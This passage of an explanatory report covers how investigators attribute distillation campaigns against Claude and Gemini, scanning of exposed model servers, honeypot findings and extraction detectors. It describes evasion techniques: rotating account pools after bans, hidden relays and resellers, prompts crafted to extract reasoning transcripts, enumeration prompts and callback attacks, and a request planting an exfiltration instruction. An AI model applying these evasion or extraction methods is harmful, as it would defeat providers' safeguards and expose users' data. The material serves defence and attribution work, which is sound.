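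Registration bursts are weaker evidence, because two hundred accounts opened in an hour may come from a script or from students whose lecturer has just told them to sign up. Anthropic found that the routes account networks exploit most are educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations. These also attract honest people in groups, and a promotional offer can bring in both honest newcomers and account sellers on the same afternoon. Later activity can help tell them apart, since students will probably use their accounts at different times and for different things, while accounts made for sale may sit idle until someone buys them.

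If several accounts log in from one device, that suggests a single operator, but the device could also be a family or library computer. Matching client software is even weaker evidence, because thousands of relays run the same public program and their requests may look alike even when their operators have no connection. A match on an unusual, privately written client would be much stronger evidence, unless a contractor had supplied the same client to several firms.

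Timing can link accounts that share nothing else. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, which Anthropic interpreted as load balancing, where a program splits one job among many accounts to finish it faster. Honest companies balance loads too, and unrelated customers can be active at the same time for ordinary reasons. Their programs often start daily jobs at midnight, and thousands may retry at the same moment after an outage. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours, but plenty of ordinary developers also switch on the day of a release. An investigator should therefore compare the suspect accounts with other busy customers in the same hours. Accounts that start, pause and stop together are more suspicious when no shared event explains the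 timing.

A ban works almost like an experiment, because the provider chooses when to impose it and can watch where the traffic goes. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. This is good evidence that one operator was using both pools, but not that it controlled everything in the second, because some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a phone maker that develops its own models. People with no interest in copying a model also replace banned accounts. The founder of an image-generation company with four employees told Cheng that he had lost, by his estimate, nearly 20 Claude accounts, and that for a time he bought another whenever one disappeared. He was evading Anthropic's restrictions on China, but he used the accounts for his own work.

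The same man needed the allowance of six or seven top-tier subscriptions for that work, which shows how hard it is to judge usage that seems out of proportion to what a customer has bought. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise providers to watch the ratio of usage to subscriptions, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. A programmer with a deadline might produce the first two by letting a coding assistant run all night. The figures in Anthropic's September report suggest that a limit on each account's usage would catch some campaigns and miss others. The last column below divides the traffic evenly among the accounts, so it gives only a rough average.

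| Traffic that Anthropic attributed | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), over ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

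Many office workers send a chatbot more than six messages a day, so a provider could have found the last two campaigns only by linking the accounts before counting their requests.

Some evidence comes from material the provider itself issued. Claude returns a coded reference to its hidden reasoning with its answers, and the customer's software can send that reference back in the next request. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved these references and reused them in new sessions to recover the reasoning. If the provider issued a reference to one account and received it from another, that would link the two accounts. This could happen innocently if a company moved a conversation from one of its accounts to another partway through.

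An investigator can also buy access from a transfer station and send a harmless prompt containing an unusual phrase. The provider then searches its logs for the phrase to find the account that carried it. Repeating this gives a rough estimate of how many accounts the station uses. Suppose the investigator sends 200 test prompts and the provider finds ten pairs in which both prompts arrived through the same account. There are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 possible pairs, and if the station picks accounts at random from a pool of N, each pair has a 1 in N chance of sharing one. The expected number of matches is 19,900 / N, so ten matches suggest a pool of about 2,000 accounts. If the station ties each customer to a few accounts, the estimate will be far too low.

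A test purchase shows that the station had access to an account, but not that the station owned the account. It may have bought access from a larger station, or the account may belong to a company whose key somebody stole.

Combining these signals carelessly can make unrelated accounts look like one campaign. Suppose that accounts A and B share a payment card, B and C have logged in from the same laptop, and C and D registered in the same minute. A program that links any two accounts with a feature in common will put all four in one cluster, although A and D have nothing in common. If one of the features is the address of a busy proxy, the cluster may include thousands of unrelated accounts. It is safer to require at least two independent features before linking accounts, and to give little weight to any feature that many accounts share.

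### What one provider cannot see

An operator who spreads his work over several AI companies leaves each with only part of the evidence. Anthropic describes an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps, in which Claude played thousands of invented people. Another company's model suggested replies for the human staff, and a third company's model made the profile pictures. Anthropic could see about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, but the instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. The other providers presumably saw only short replies and portraits. Anthropic passed the details on to them.

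Model copying can be split between providers in the same way. According to Anthropic, before Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model, it collected answers about cybersecurity from another American laboratory's best model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Each provider's logs recorded only part of the process. The grading requests alone might have looked like a company checking the quality of its own product.

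A provider may also think a campaign has ended when it has only moved elsewhere. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) offers early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%. But some distillers may switch to other models. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu first tried to draw cyber-security skills from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because the safeguards were degrading the results, and switched to an older Claude model and to another laboratory's. A drop in distillation at one provider may therefore accompany a rise at another, which only a comparison of the two would reveal.

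The third immediate action that NSA, CISA and FBI recommend is to correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. This is useful because, according to the agencies, the Chinese companies switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. For example, one provider might ban 900 accounts at two o'clock, and five minutes later another might see 900 quiet accounts jump to their limits. Neither event is remarkable alone, but together they suggest a single operator, unless the first provider also had an outage at two o'clock, which would have sent its honest customers to the same competitor.

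Companies had begun sharing information before the advisory. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on China that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked where the requests came from. Eleven days later, Anthropic described DeepSeek's activity on Claude. It said of the campaigns generally that industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms, and reported sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Team Cymru, which could see connections to the relays but not prompts, gave the affected providers the relays' addresses. A provider can match these addresses against accounts whose prompts it holds.

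The US government made the same accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the memorandum's reference to campaigns "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection". This total covers American frontier models in general, so no single company could check it against its own logs. The September advisory is more specific and lists the models each company copied. DeepSeek's list includes versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, from four competing developers. The list needs some care, because it gives GPT-5 as a source for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, although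 R1 came out months before GPT-5.

Sharing information also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. If one laboratory flags an address and a second blocks it on that advice, the block is not further evidence against the address. Likewise, a government agency's finding adds independent support to a company's accusation only if the agency had evidence that did not come from the company. Mistakes spread too, so an honest customer who shares an address with a relay could quickly lose access to several providers.

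### Requests from people who chose another model

Linkage works best when everyone using a group of accounts is working for its operator. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been sending other people's requests through such accounts. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its own model, Kimi. Moonshot forwarded some of their requests to Claude through a proxy network, showed them Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges as training material. Most of the 5,380 accounts in the network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek looked for requests from certain programming tools, such as Claude Code, and relayed some of them to Claude.

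Such traffic has few of the usual signs of copying because real people wrote the requests for their own purposes, so the subjects and styles vary. The content can also point to the wrong culprit. One user, whom Anthropic assessed as probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought he was asking Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. DeepSeek relayed requests from an IT operator working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry, and those requests exposed live passwords for a government database. An investigator who read only the prompts might have reported that the Chinese and Russian militaries were using Claude. According to Anthropic, neither user had chosen Claude, and probably neither knew that an American company was receiving his data.

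Xiaomi saved its users' conversations with its own MiMo models and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data, but Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi served Claude's answers to those users. Many of the conversations had reached Xiaomi through third-party routing services popular in the United States and Europe. A request that Anthropic received from a proxy account might therefore have been written weeks earlier by a developer in Lyon, who sent it to Xiaomi through a routing service.

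Timing may distinguish relaying from replaying. A live relay has to forward each request at once because somebody is waiting for the answer, so its traffic should rise and fall with the users' working day. Replayed conversations can run at any hour and in any order. A test purchase gives firmer evidence. If an investigator sends Kimi a sentence that exists nowhere else and it arrives at Claude's endpoint seconds later, someone between the two has forwarded it. That could still be an aggregator that substitutes one model for another without telling either company, so the investigator should buy access directly from Moonshot.

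### Conversation logs for sale

A company can also train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests. Operators of proxy services often save their users' conversations without the users' knowledge and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used conversations bought from data vendors, which had got them from applications and routing services that kept logs. Ordinary users wrote the prompts, and the accounts belonged to the intermediaries. Even if a provider links all of those accounts, it will find the seller and not the company that trained on the answers.

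According to Anthropic, MiniMax ran a reseller itself, through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes from this that MiniMax built the service to collect conversations for training. The hidden ownership is suspicious, but the choice of models is weaker evidence, because people in China can get Chinese models directly and would pay a reseller mainly for the ones they can't.

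To prove a sale, investigators need evidence from outside the endpoint, such as an invoice, a former employee's account or a copy of the data. Test prompts can also help. If sentences that an investigator invented for them appear in a dataset that a vendor is offering, the vendor or one of its suppliers has been logging the station the investigator used. Connecting the dataset to a particular buyer is harder, and a buyer may say it believed the users had agreed to the sale. SenseTime left traces at Anthropic in another way, by also using Claude to write the software for its distillation work and to launch and monitor the training runs. If its engineers had used a different model for those jobs, Anthropic's logs might have contained nothing about SenseTime.

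## Which traffic patterns show that someone is scanning for endpoints?

Before thieves can use or resell access to a model, they must find an endpoint that accepts their requests. Many owners make this easy by running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on servers they leave open to the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running such models, has no built-in authentication. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the internet every day for a year and found Ollama at 152,137 addresses. Other exposed servers are proxies that hold their owner's keys to commercial models, and anyone who reaches one may be able to use GPT or Claude at the owner's expense.

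Enumeration usually involves one source that requests many models in turn, sends each the same trivial prompt and does nothing with the answers. Ordinary customers tend to use one or two models, and their prompts vary. But a company's own monitoring tool may also send "hi" to every model once a minute to check that they are all running, so on a busy gateway this pattern is weak evidence of scanning. The clearest public evidence comes from servers that have no customers.

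### How a decoy model server works

A honeypot is a decoy system that records the behaviour of whoever contacts it. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes one called Ollure, which imitates an Ollama server without running a model. When a visitor asks which models are available, Ollure returns an invented list. When a visitor sends a prompt, it returns a prepared answer after two or three seconds, about as long as a real model took in the team's tests. It also simulates model downloads, taking 512 seconds for a model with eight billion parameters. Ollure logs each visitor's address, client software and requests. A more elaborate version can also do sums, repeat words on request and remember a visitor for half an hour.

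The decoy that Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) describe in *InferD* picks its replies from a pool of 40 to 60 prepared ones. A real model would be more convincing, but they argue against using one because it costs more, makes results hard to reproduce and gives attackers a live model to abuse. A firewall rule stops the decoy from opening connections of its own, so attackers cannot use it to reach other systems. They also warn that such software often runs in a container, an isolated package with its own network, and that the standard set-up replaces every visitor's address with the container gateway's. This would ruin any attempt at attribution, and it is easy to miss because no error appears and the log looks complete.

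A decoy has no legitimate customers, so investigators don't have to filter out their traffic. But it does attract research scanners, and it records only the people who contact it. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* shows that people can find Ollama servers without scanning, by searching the index of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. An attacker who picked a few targets from that index might never touch a decoy. Others may leave once they notice that the "model" cannot reason. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that the most capable visitors are the most likely to notice, so a decoy's log gives only a minimum count of sophisticated activity. A decoy also can't show what a visitor would have done with a working model.

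### The GreyNoise campaigns

GreyNoise, a company that studies internet scanning with a worldwide network of sensors, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. It identified two campaigns among them.

The callback campaign lasted the whole period and used server-side request forgery to make servers contact an outside address. Some attacks told Ollama to download a model but gave a web address in place of the model's name. Others exploited connections to Twilio, a text-messaging service. If an attack worked, the server contacted one of 580 domains belonging to a public testing service, which notified the sender. The requests came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, and 99% of the attacks had the same client fingerprint. Over Christmas, GreyNoise recorded 1,688 sessions in 48 hours.

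The enumeration campaign began on 28 December and came from just two addresses. They sent 80,469 sessions in eleven days, about five a minute, which was 88% of everything the honeypots recorded. The requests tried more than 73 model endpoints, covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI. GreyNoise believes the senders were looking for misconfigured proxies that would give them access to paid models. It published the most common prompts:

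| What the prompt contained | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| The word "hi" | 32,716 |
| A question about the number of US states | 27,778 |
| The same question, then "What is todays date? What model are you?" | 17,979 |
| Nothing | 8,073 |
| A question about how often the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry" | 2,024 |

These add up to 88,570, more than the campaign's total number of sessions. Either some sessions contained several prompts or the table includes other traffic.

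### Why harmless questions identify a model

Any sensible reply to "hi" shows that the endpoint works without a password. If the sender asked for GPT-4o by name, a reply also suggests that the server has a key for it, although a badly configured proxy might pass every request to the same cheap model.

The other questions help to check this. A script can easily look for "50" in the answer about the states, which rules out many servers that return a fixed page or an error. The answer about the date may show whether the model has access to a clock or is guessing from its training data. Asking the model its name is the most direct test, but models sometimes get their own names wrong, and whoever runs the server can instruct a model to give a false one.

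Asking a model to count the letters in "strawberry" tests its quality. Models process text as tokens rather than letters, and older ones often gave the wrong number. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a newsletter article about the campaign, calls the question an effective way to find out whether a model is close to the best available. The question is probably less useful now, because it is famous and a weak model may have learned the answer.

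None of these prompts would trigger a content filter. A single answer rarely identifies an exact version, but LLMmap shows that a few more questions can be enough.

The questions have since become harder to answer from a script. Between June and September 2026, about 60% of the prompts to Ollure's main text endpoint were sums. Another 1,536 asked it to reverse a string of letters, and nearly every string was new. Prepared answers don't work for new strings, so these questions can expose a decoy as well as test a model.

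### What a network fingerprint shows

An attacker can easily change addresses, so investigators also compare the software that makes the connection. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) introduces the JA4 family of methods, which turn technical details of a connection into short codes called fingerprints.

JA4 summarises the Client Hello, the unencrypted message with which a program starts an encrypted connection and lists the options it supports. One of the fingerprints for the Chrome browser is `t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_e5627efa2ab1`. The first part shows that Chrome connected over TCP, the usual way of carrying web traffic, with version 1.3 of the TLS encryption standard. It also shows that Chrome named the site it wanted, offered 15 encryption methods and 16 extensions, and asked to use HTTP/2. The second part is a condensed code for the encryption methods, and the third is a condensed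 code for the extensions and related settings. An investigator can match some parts and ignore the rest. GreyNoise could follow one scanner that kept changing its encryption method because only the middle part of its fingerprint changed.

JA4H summarises a web request, including its method, number of headers and whether it has cookies. JA4T covers the settings the operating system uses to open a connection. Ollama servers normally use unencrypted HTTP, so their visitors send no Client Hello. This probably explains why GreyNoise published JA4H and JA4T values for these attacks but no JA4 values.

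An attacker who moves to a new server usually keeps the same software and therefore the same TLS fingerprint, which depends on the client's software rather than its location (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). The study also found that a single tool can have several JA4 values, depending on how it connects. Software updates can change the value too, and a relay that opens its own connection to the endpoint replaces the visitor's fingerprint with its own.

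A match is much weaker evidence of a shared operator, because unrelated programs often use the same encryption library. *Accurate TLS Fingerprinting using Destination Context and Knowledge Bases* (2020) identified this as a basic problem with the method. In one of APNIC's examples, the hacking tool Sliver has the same JA4 value as Addigy, a product for managing a company's Apple devices, because both are written in Go. APNIC distinguishes them by also fingerprinting the servers they connect to, but this doesn't help at a honeypot, because the honeypot itself is always the server.

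The fingerprint from the callback campaign begins with `po11nn060000`, which means a POST request over HTTP/1.1 with six headers, no cookies, no referring page and no preferred language. Many short scripts send requests like this. The fingerprint of LummaC2, a program that steals passwords, begins the same way except that it shows five headers. The rest of the fingerprint can narrow the match, but GreyNoise thinks the tool was probably Nuclei, a vulnerability scanner that anyone can download for free. The 62 addresses may therefore have belonged to one person or to several people who ran the same program.

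Hammouchi and Lenzini describe a case with stronger evidence of a connection. Their decoy received 601 requests carrying a program that searches a server for API keys and cloud passwords. The requests came from one address at a Tunisian mobile carrier and two at the cloud company DigitalOcean in Germany. Requests from all three addresses used the same unusual client name. The German requests began three days after the Tunisian ones and carried an expanded version of the same program. The researchers conclude only that the sources shared a tool. One operator may have moved to a new server, or two operators may have got the program from the same developer.

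### Researchers or criminals?

GreyNoise judged that the callback campaign was "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters" (people who report flaws for a reward), because researchers commonly use callbacks to test for vulnerabilities. It added that the campaign's scale and Christmas timing suggested grey-hat work, which means testing systems without permission but not necessarily to do harm.

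The method is weak evidence either way, since a thief also needs to know whether an attack works. Researchers at the security company Zenity saw the same kind of test over three weeks in spring 2026 and blamed "threat actors" in *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon*. Bug bounties usually cover only companies that have invited testing, and someone who scans unknown servers can't know whether their owners have. GreyNoise also took the consistent fingerprints as a sign of rented servers rather than a botnet (a network of infected computers), but infected computers running the same malware could have equally consistent fingerprints.

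Hostile-looking requests can also come from testers. Elzer and colleagues present a series of requests from a Russian internet provider as an exploitation campaign. The sender tried to read the server's cloud settings and to plant an instruction that would send users' data to `attacker.example.com`. That domain is reserved for examples, so the data would have reached nobody. Several other requests included the words "canary" or "probe". The sender may have been running an off-the-shelf test without permission, and "unauthorised tester" would be a safer description than "researcher" or "attacker". The same is true of the callback campaign.

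GreyNoise was more confident about the enumeration campaign, which it attributed to a "professional threat actor conducting reconnaissance." It based this mainly on the history of the two addresses. Both had been used to try to exploit known vulnerabilities, over 200 in all, including React2Shell (a flaw in the React web framework) and a flaw in a TP-Link home router. GreyNoise's sensors had recorded the pair more than 4 million times.

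However, both addresses belong to hosting companies, 1337 Services GmbH and Pfcloud UG, which rent servers to many customers. A server may have had several tenants, and a tenant may let others use it. The history is weaker evidence if many servers at those companies have similar histories. Suppose every server rented by a criminal has a record of attacks. If half of the other servers have one too, finding a record only doubles the odds that the present tenant is a criminal. If only one in fifty does, finding a record multiplies the odds by fifty. GreyNoise could estimate the real proportion by checking its own data for neighbouring addresses.

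React2Shell became public only in early December 2025, so attacks using it came at most a few weeks before the enumeration began. That short gap makes a change of tenant less likely. But many unrelated groups were exploiting the flaw by then, so its use does little to identify anyone. Vulnerability scans and model queries that alternated within the same hours and shared a fingerprint would be much stronger evidence of a single user.

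The evidence supports "threat actor" better than "professional". GreyNoise argues that 80,000 requests represent an investment, but a short script on two rented servers could send them at almost no cost. The campaign probably reached many other servers, so it may have been much larger, but a larger scan need not take more skill. The sender also used the same two addresses for eleven days and repeated the same few prompts thousands of times. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* concludes from this conspicuous behavior, and from the React2Shell attempts, that the actor was an opportunistic criminal looking for money. That conclusion fits the evidence better than a careful professional does, although the paper's title overstates how new the activity was, since Sysdig had described thieves probing hosted models in 2024.

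Two other observers recorded similar queries. The security company Defused reported an actor looking for OpenAI, Gemini and Claude endpoints on several types of honeypot. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found that question repeatedly in his honeypot logs for the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. He thought the sender wanted to find open models "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them". These reports confirm that the scanning was widespread, but they don't identify the scanner. Anyone can now copy the published prompts, so their appearance in a later campaign would be weak evidence that the same actor had returned.

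### Later measurements

Honeypots recorded much more scanning during 2026. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* covers honeypots on several cloud platforms, and Elzer and colleagues give figures for HIVE-AI, a honeypot that imitates five kinds of AI service. The counts are not strictly comparable because each team used different honeypots and counted different things.

| Decoys | Period | Recorded activity | Addresses |
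|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity Labs | 22 February to 3 June 2026 | About 60,000 simple test requests and 31,000 requests for model lists | Over 1,400 |
| InferD | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 24,192 requests | 2,342 |
| Ollure | 29 June to 20 September 2026 | 290,887 requests | 2,793 |
| HIVE-AI | 20 days | 16,682 requests | 1,229 |

A rise in requests may mean only that someone has left a script running, because a few addresses can account for most of the traffic. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single Ollure decoy, 22% of the total for all four decoys, while the median visitor sent two or three. One of Zenity's visitors sent "Hi" exactly 2,619 times to each of eight models. Another sent "hello" to 31 models in about 23,000 requests, while trying 40 API keys.

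The number of decoys an address contacts is also hard to interpret. About 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four Ollure decoys, and 8% contacted all four. A complete scan of the internet from one address should reach all of them. Elzer and colleagues suggest that few actors run complete scans, or that actors divide each scan among many addresses. Fingerprints might help distinguish these explanations, but only if the actors don't all use the same free tools.

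The studies seem to differ on how often scanners return. In InferD's data, 71% of addresses sent a single request. At Ollure, 66% of visits by an address to a particular decoy involved more than one request, but the team counted every further request as a return, even one a second later. InferD also imitated many services besides Ollama, so it probably attracted more of the general scanners that check each open port once and move on.

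Repeated visits are not necessarily hostile either. Each day, Xu and colleagues asked every Ollama server they could find for its list of models and its version number. Those two types of request make up half of everything Ollure recorded. A honeypot would have logged the team as a persistent visitor carrying out reconnaissance for a year. Anyone who wants a current list of servers has to keep scanning, because half of the addresses in the study had an Ollama server on five days or fewer.

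Visitors' next actions reveal more about their purpose. At Ollure, 1,013 addresses sent prompts to the main text endpoint, but only 45 tried to make the server download a model and 16 tried to create one. Some of these requests contained code for mining cryptocurrency. Research scanners have no need to do that. They also don't need to try 40 API keys, as one of Zenity's visitors did, to measure how many servers are open.

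### Comparing four kinds of source

The table compares the traffic that four kinds of source are likely to produce. The first two columns are based mainly on the scans and honeypot records above. The column for competitors draws on providers' reports of model copying. The last column is an inference from what a patient actor would want to avoid, because none of these honeypot studies identifies an intelligence service among its visitors.

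| | Research scanner | Criminal looking for free access | Competitor | Patient intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | A few requests per server, often without a prompt | Sometimes tens of thousands of trivial prompts | Little scanning, then heavy use of commercial models | Very few requests |
| Spread of addresses | Usually a few, often with a public owner | A few rented servers, or many with the same tool | Many accounts, often through resellers | Possibly a new address for each target |
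| Repetition | Regular, sometimes for months | The same prompts or keys again and again | Many varied prompts on chosen subjects | Little or none |
| Follow-up | A publication or a warning to the owner | Use or sale of access, theft of keys, cryptocurrency mining | Training a model on the answers | A later intrusion, perhaps from elsewhere |

The enumeration campaign fits the criminal column best. It used two rented servers, repeated trivial prompts and looked for access to paid models. Follow-up activity would have been the strongest evidence, but GreyNoise did not report any. A researcher running an unusually intrusive survey could have sent the same queries, though the addresses' history makes this less likely.

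Wiz's *LLMjacking via Laravel exploitation* describes criminals whose script checked what stolen credentials could do without sending the models any prompts, probably to avoid detection. Their traffic would look more like an intelligence service's than like the GreyNoise campaign's in volume and repetition. An investigator should therefore not treat a small number of careful requests as a sign that a state is responsible.

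A competitor has little reason to scan for Ollama servers, because it can download most of the models they run. It might want a proxy with keys to commercial models, but buying access from a reseller is easier and more reliable. A honeypot that imitates an exposed server would probably receive none of the traffic that goes through a reseller.

An intelligence service could also buy a list of open servers or take one from a public index, and then attack from different addresses. To connect a scan with a later attack, an investigator can plant a different false API key in each decoy. If someone uses one of the keys weeks later, the investigator can tell which decoy it came from, even if the address and client software have changed. The person using the key may not be the one who stole it, since it may have been sold. Hammouchi and Lenzini built this feature into InferD, but nobody used its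 false keys in the first eight weeks. They had not yet placed the keys where thieves were likely to look.

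## Which patterns in the queries suggest that a model is being copied?

Decoy servers are unlikely to record a competitor's copying, so the provider has to find it in its own logs, where ordinary customers may be making very similar requests. The provider looks for a query-pattern signature, which is a regularity in the content, volume or timing of many queries that distinguishes a copying campaign from ordinary use.

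### What providers report

In February 2026, Anthropic described three campaigns against Claude, and Google Threat Intelligence Group described one against Gemini.

| Campaign | Reported size | What the queries asked for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, on Claude | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning on many kinds of task, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot, on Claude | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision, operating a computer |
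| MiniMax, on Claude | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding by software agents, coordinating several tools |
| Unnamed, on Gemini | Over 100,000 prompts | Full reasoning text, in languages other than English |

Anthropic lists three hallmarks of copying: a very large volume of queries concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is valuable for training a model. A laboratory whose own model is poor at coding, for example, has good reason to focus on coding. But DeepSeek's queries covered many kinds of task, and Google inferred the purpose of the campaign it reported partly from the breadth of the questions. An investigator who looked only for narrow subjects could have missed both campaigns. In both, the attackers wanted the same kind of answer.

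A program that collects training data from a model writes repetitive prompts. It puts each new problem into the same template so that the answers come back in a uniform format. Ordinary business software also uses templates, so a template alone is weak evidence of copying.

Requests for written-out reasoning are a stronger sign of copying. Claude works through a problem in text before it answers, and Anthropic calls transcripts of this reasoning the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A student model trained on the transcript of a maths problem can learn the steps as well as the answer. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out. In the Gemini campaign, the prompts told the model to keep its "thinking content" in the user's main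 language. A customer in Warsaw might innocently want that, since Gemini shows users a summary of its reasoning. The prompts were suspicious because over 100,000 of them, on a wide range of subjects, had the same aim.

DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader. In reinforcement learning, a model in training produces answers, a second model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a rubric for scoring the answers. These requests may be especially useful to an investigator because the graded answers could come from the unreleased model. But many companies have one model grade another, often to check a customer-service chatbot.

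Some campaigns collect questions instead of answers. Anthropic says distillers may want tens of thousands of unique tasks to train their own models on, but a textbook publisher might ask for the same thing. DeepSeek requested "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks these were probably for training DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from such subjects, but any company running a chatbot under Chinese content rules could use similar replies.

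### Why request counts reveal little

Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. If an account was active for three months, that is about seven exchanges a day, which is as unremarkable as the averages for Xiaomi's and Moonshot's later campaigns.

The number of exchanges per account also varied widely between campaigns. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so its 3.4 million exchanges must have averaged more than 3,400 per account. Alibaba's later campaign comprised more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Dividing this total by the 3,500 accounts active on the busiest day gives about 43,000 per account, but this is probably too high because new accounts replaced banned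 ones during the campaign.

The total size of a campaign is no better a guide than the number of requests per account, because copying can take no more requests than a large retailer's chatbot could send in a morning. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the February total, and the Shanghai Jiao Tong University team that used OpenAI's o1 built its training set from only about 5,000 answers.

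### Two early detectors

Before large language models were widely available, research on detecting copying mostly dealt with models that classify images. *PRADA* (2018) examines attacks on models that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. In one attack, the copier starts with 100 real images of digits, ten of each, and makes slightly altered versions to find where the model's answer changes from, say, 3 to 8. Each round doubles the number of images, so after ten rounds there are 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400, nearly all of them artificial.

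PRADA's detector measures how far apart an account's queries are. An ordinary user's images are mostly unrelated, so the distance from each one to its nearest neighbour should follow a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve around a typical value. The distances might be 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8. A copier who sends altered versions of some images might produce 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 7, 7, 8 and 8, because each altered image is close to its original and the originals are far apart. The detector uses the Shapiro–Wilk test to give the distances a score between 0 and 1 for how well they fit a normal distribution, and raises an alarm if the score is too low.

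*D-ADD* (2025) points out that this assumes a hostile account mixes queries from clearly different sources, such as real images and artificial ones. An attacker who sends only natural queries may not leave a gap in the distances.

Stateful detection began as a defence against a different attack, in which someone alters an image slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker usually has to try many nearly identical versions, so the detector in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) keeps a history of queries. It averages the distances between each new query and the nearest earlier ones, and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag only 0.1% of the model's training images if they arrived in random order.

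Other researchers applied the idea to copying because, as *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains, some copiers also make each query by slightly altering an earlier one. Storing and comparing every query takes a lot of memory and computation. According to *Blacklight* (2020), the original detector worked only on small image collections and reset itself after each detection. It caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue the attack. Harmless queries can also be very similar to each other, which causes false alarms, according to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024).

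This is a bigger problem with text. A distiller wants varied examples because near-duplicate questions add little to a training set, but an honest company's e-mail program may send "Summarise this message" with every request.

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (June 2026), Liu, Guo and Dong tested the older methods on text. PRADA, which had originally detected every attack on images without a false alarm, flagged 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers. SEAT, which was also designed for images and looks for pairs of similar queries, flagged 14.3% of harmless users and 15.0% of attackers, so both detectors worked about as well as flagging accounts at random.

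### Comparing whole windows of traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong's detector tests whether a window of 1,500 queries is distributed like the provider's past traffic, rather than classifying single queries or looking for duplicates. The window can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service.

The detector first converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that queries about similar things get similar lists. The researchers used a small, publicly available embedding model called bge-small-en-v1.5. The detector then compares the window with a sample of past traffic using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For m past queries x and n incoming queries y, the formula is:

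MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] × Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] × Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] × Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here k measures the similarity between two embeddings. It is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The first two sums leave out comparisons of a query with itself. The formula adds the average similarity within the past traffic to the average similarity within the incoming window, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. The result should be close to zero if both sets come from the same kind of traffic, and it is positive if queries resemble others in their own set more than they resemble those in the other set.

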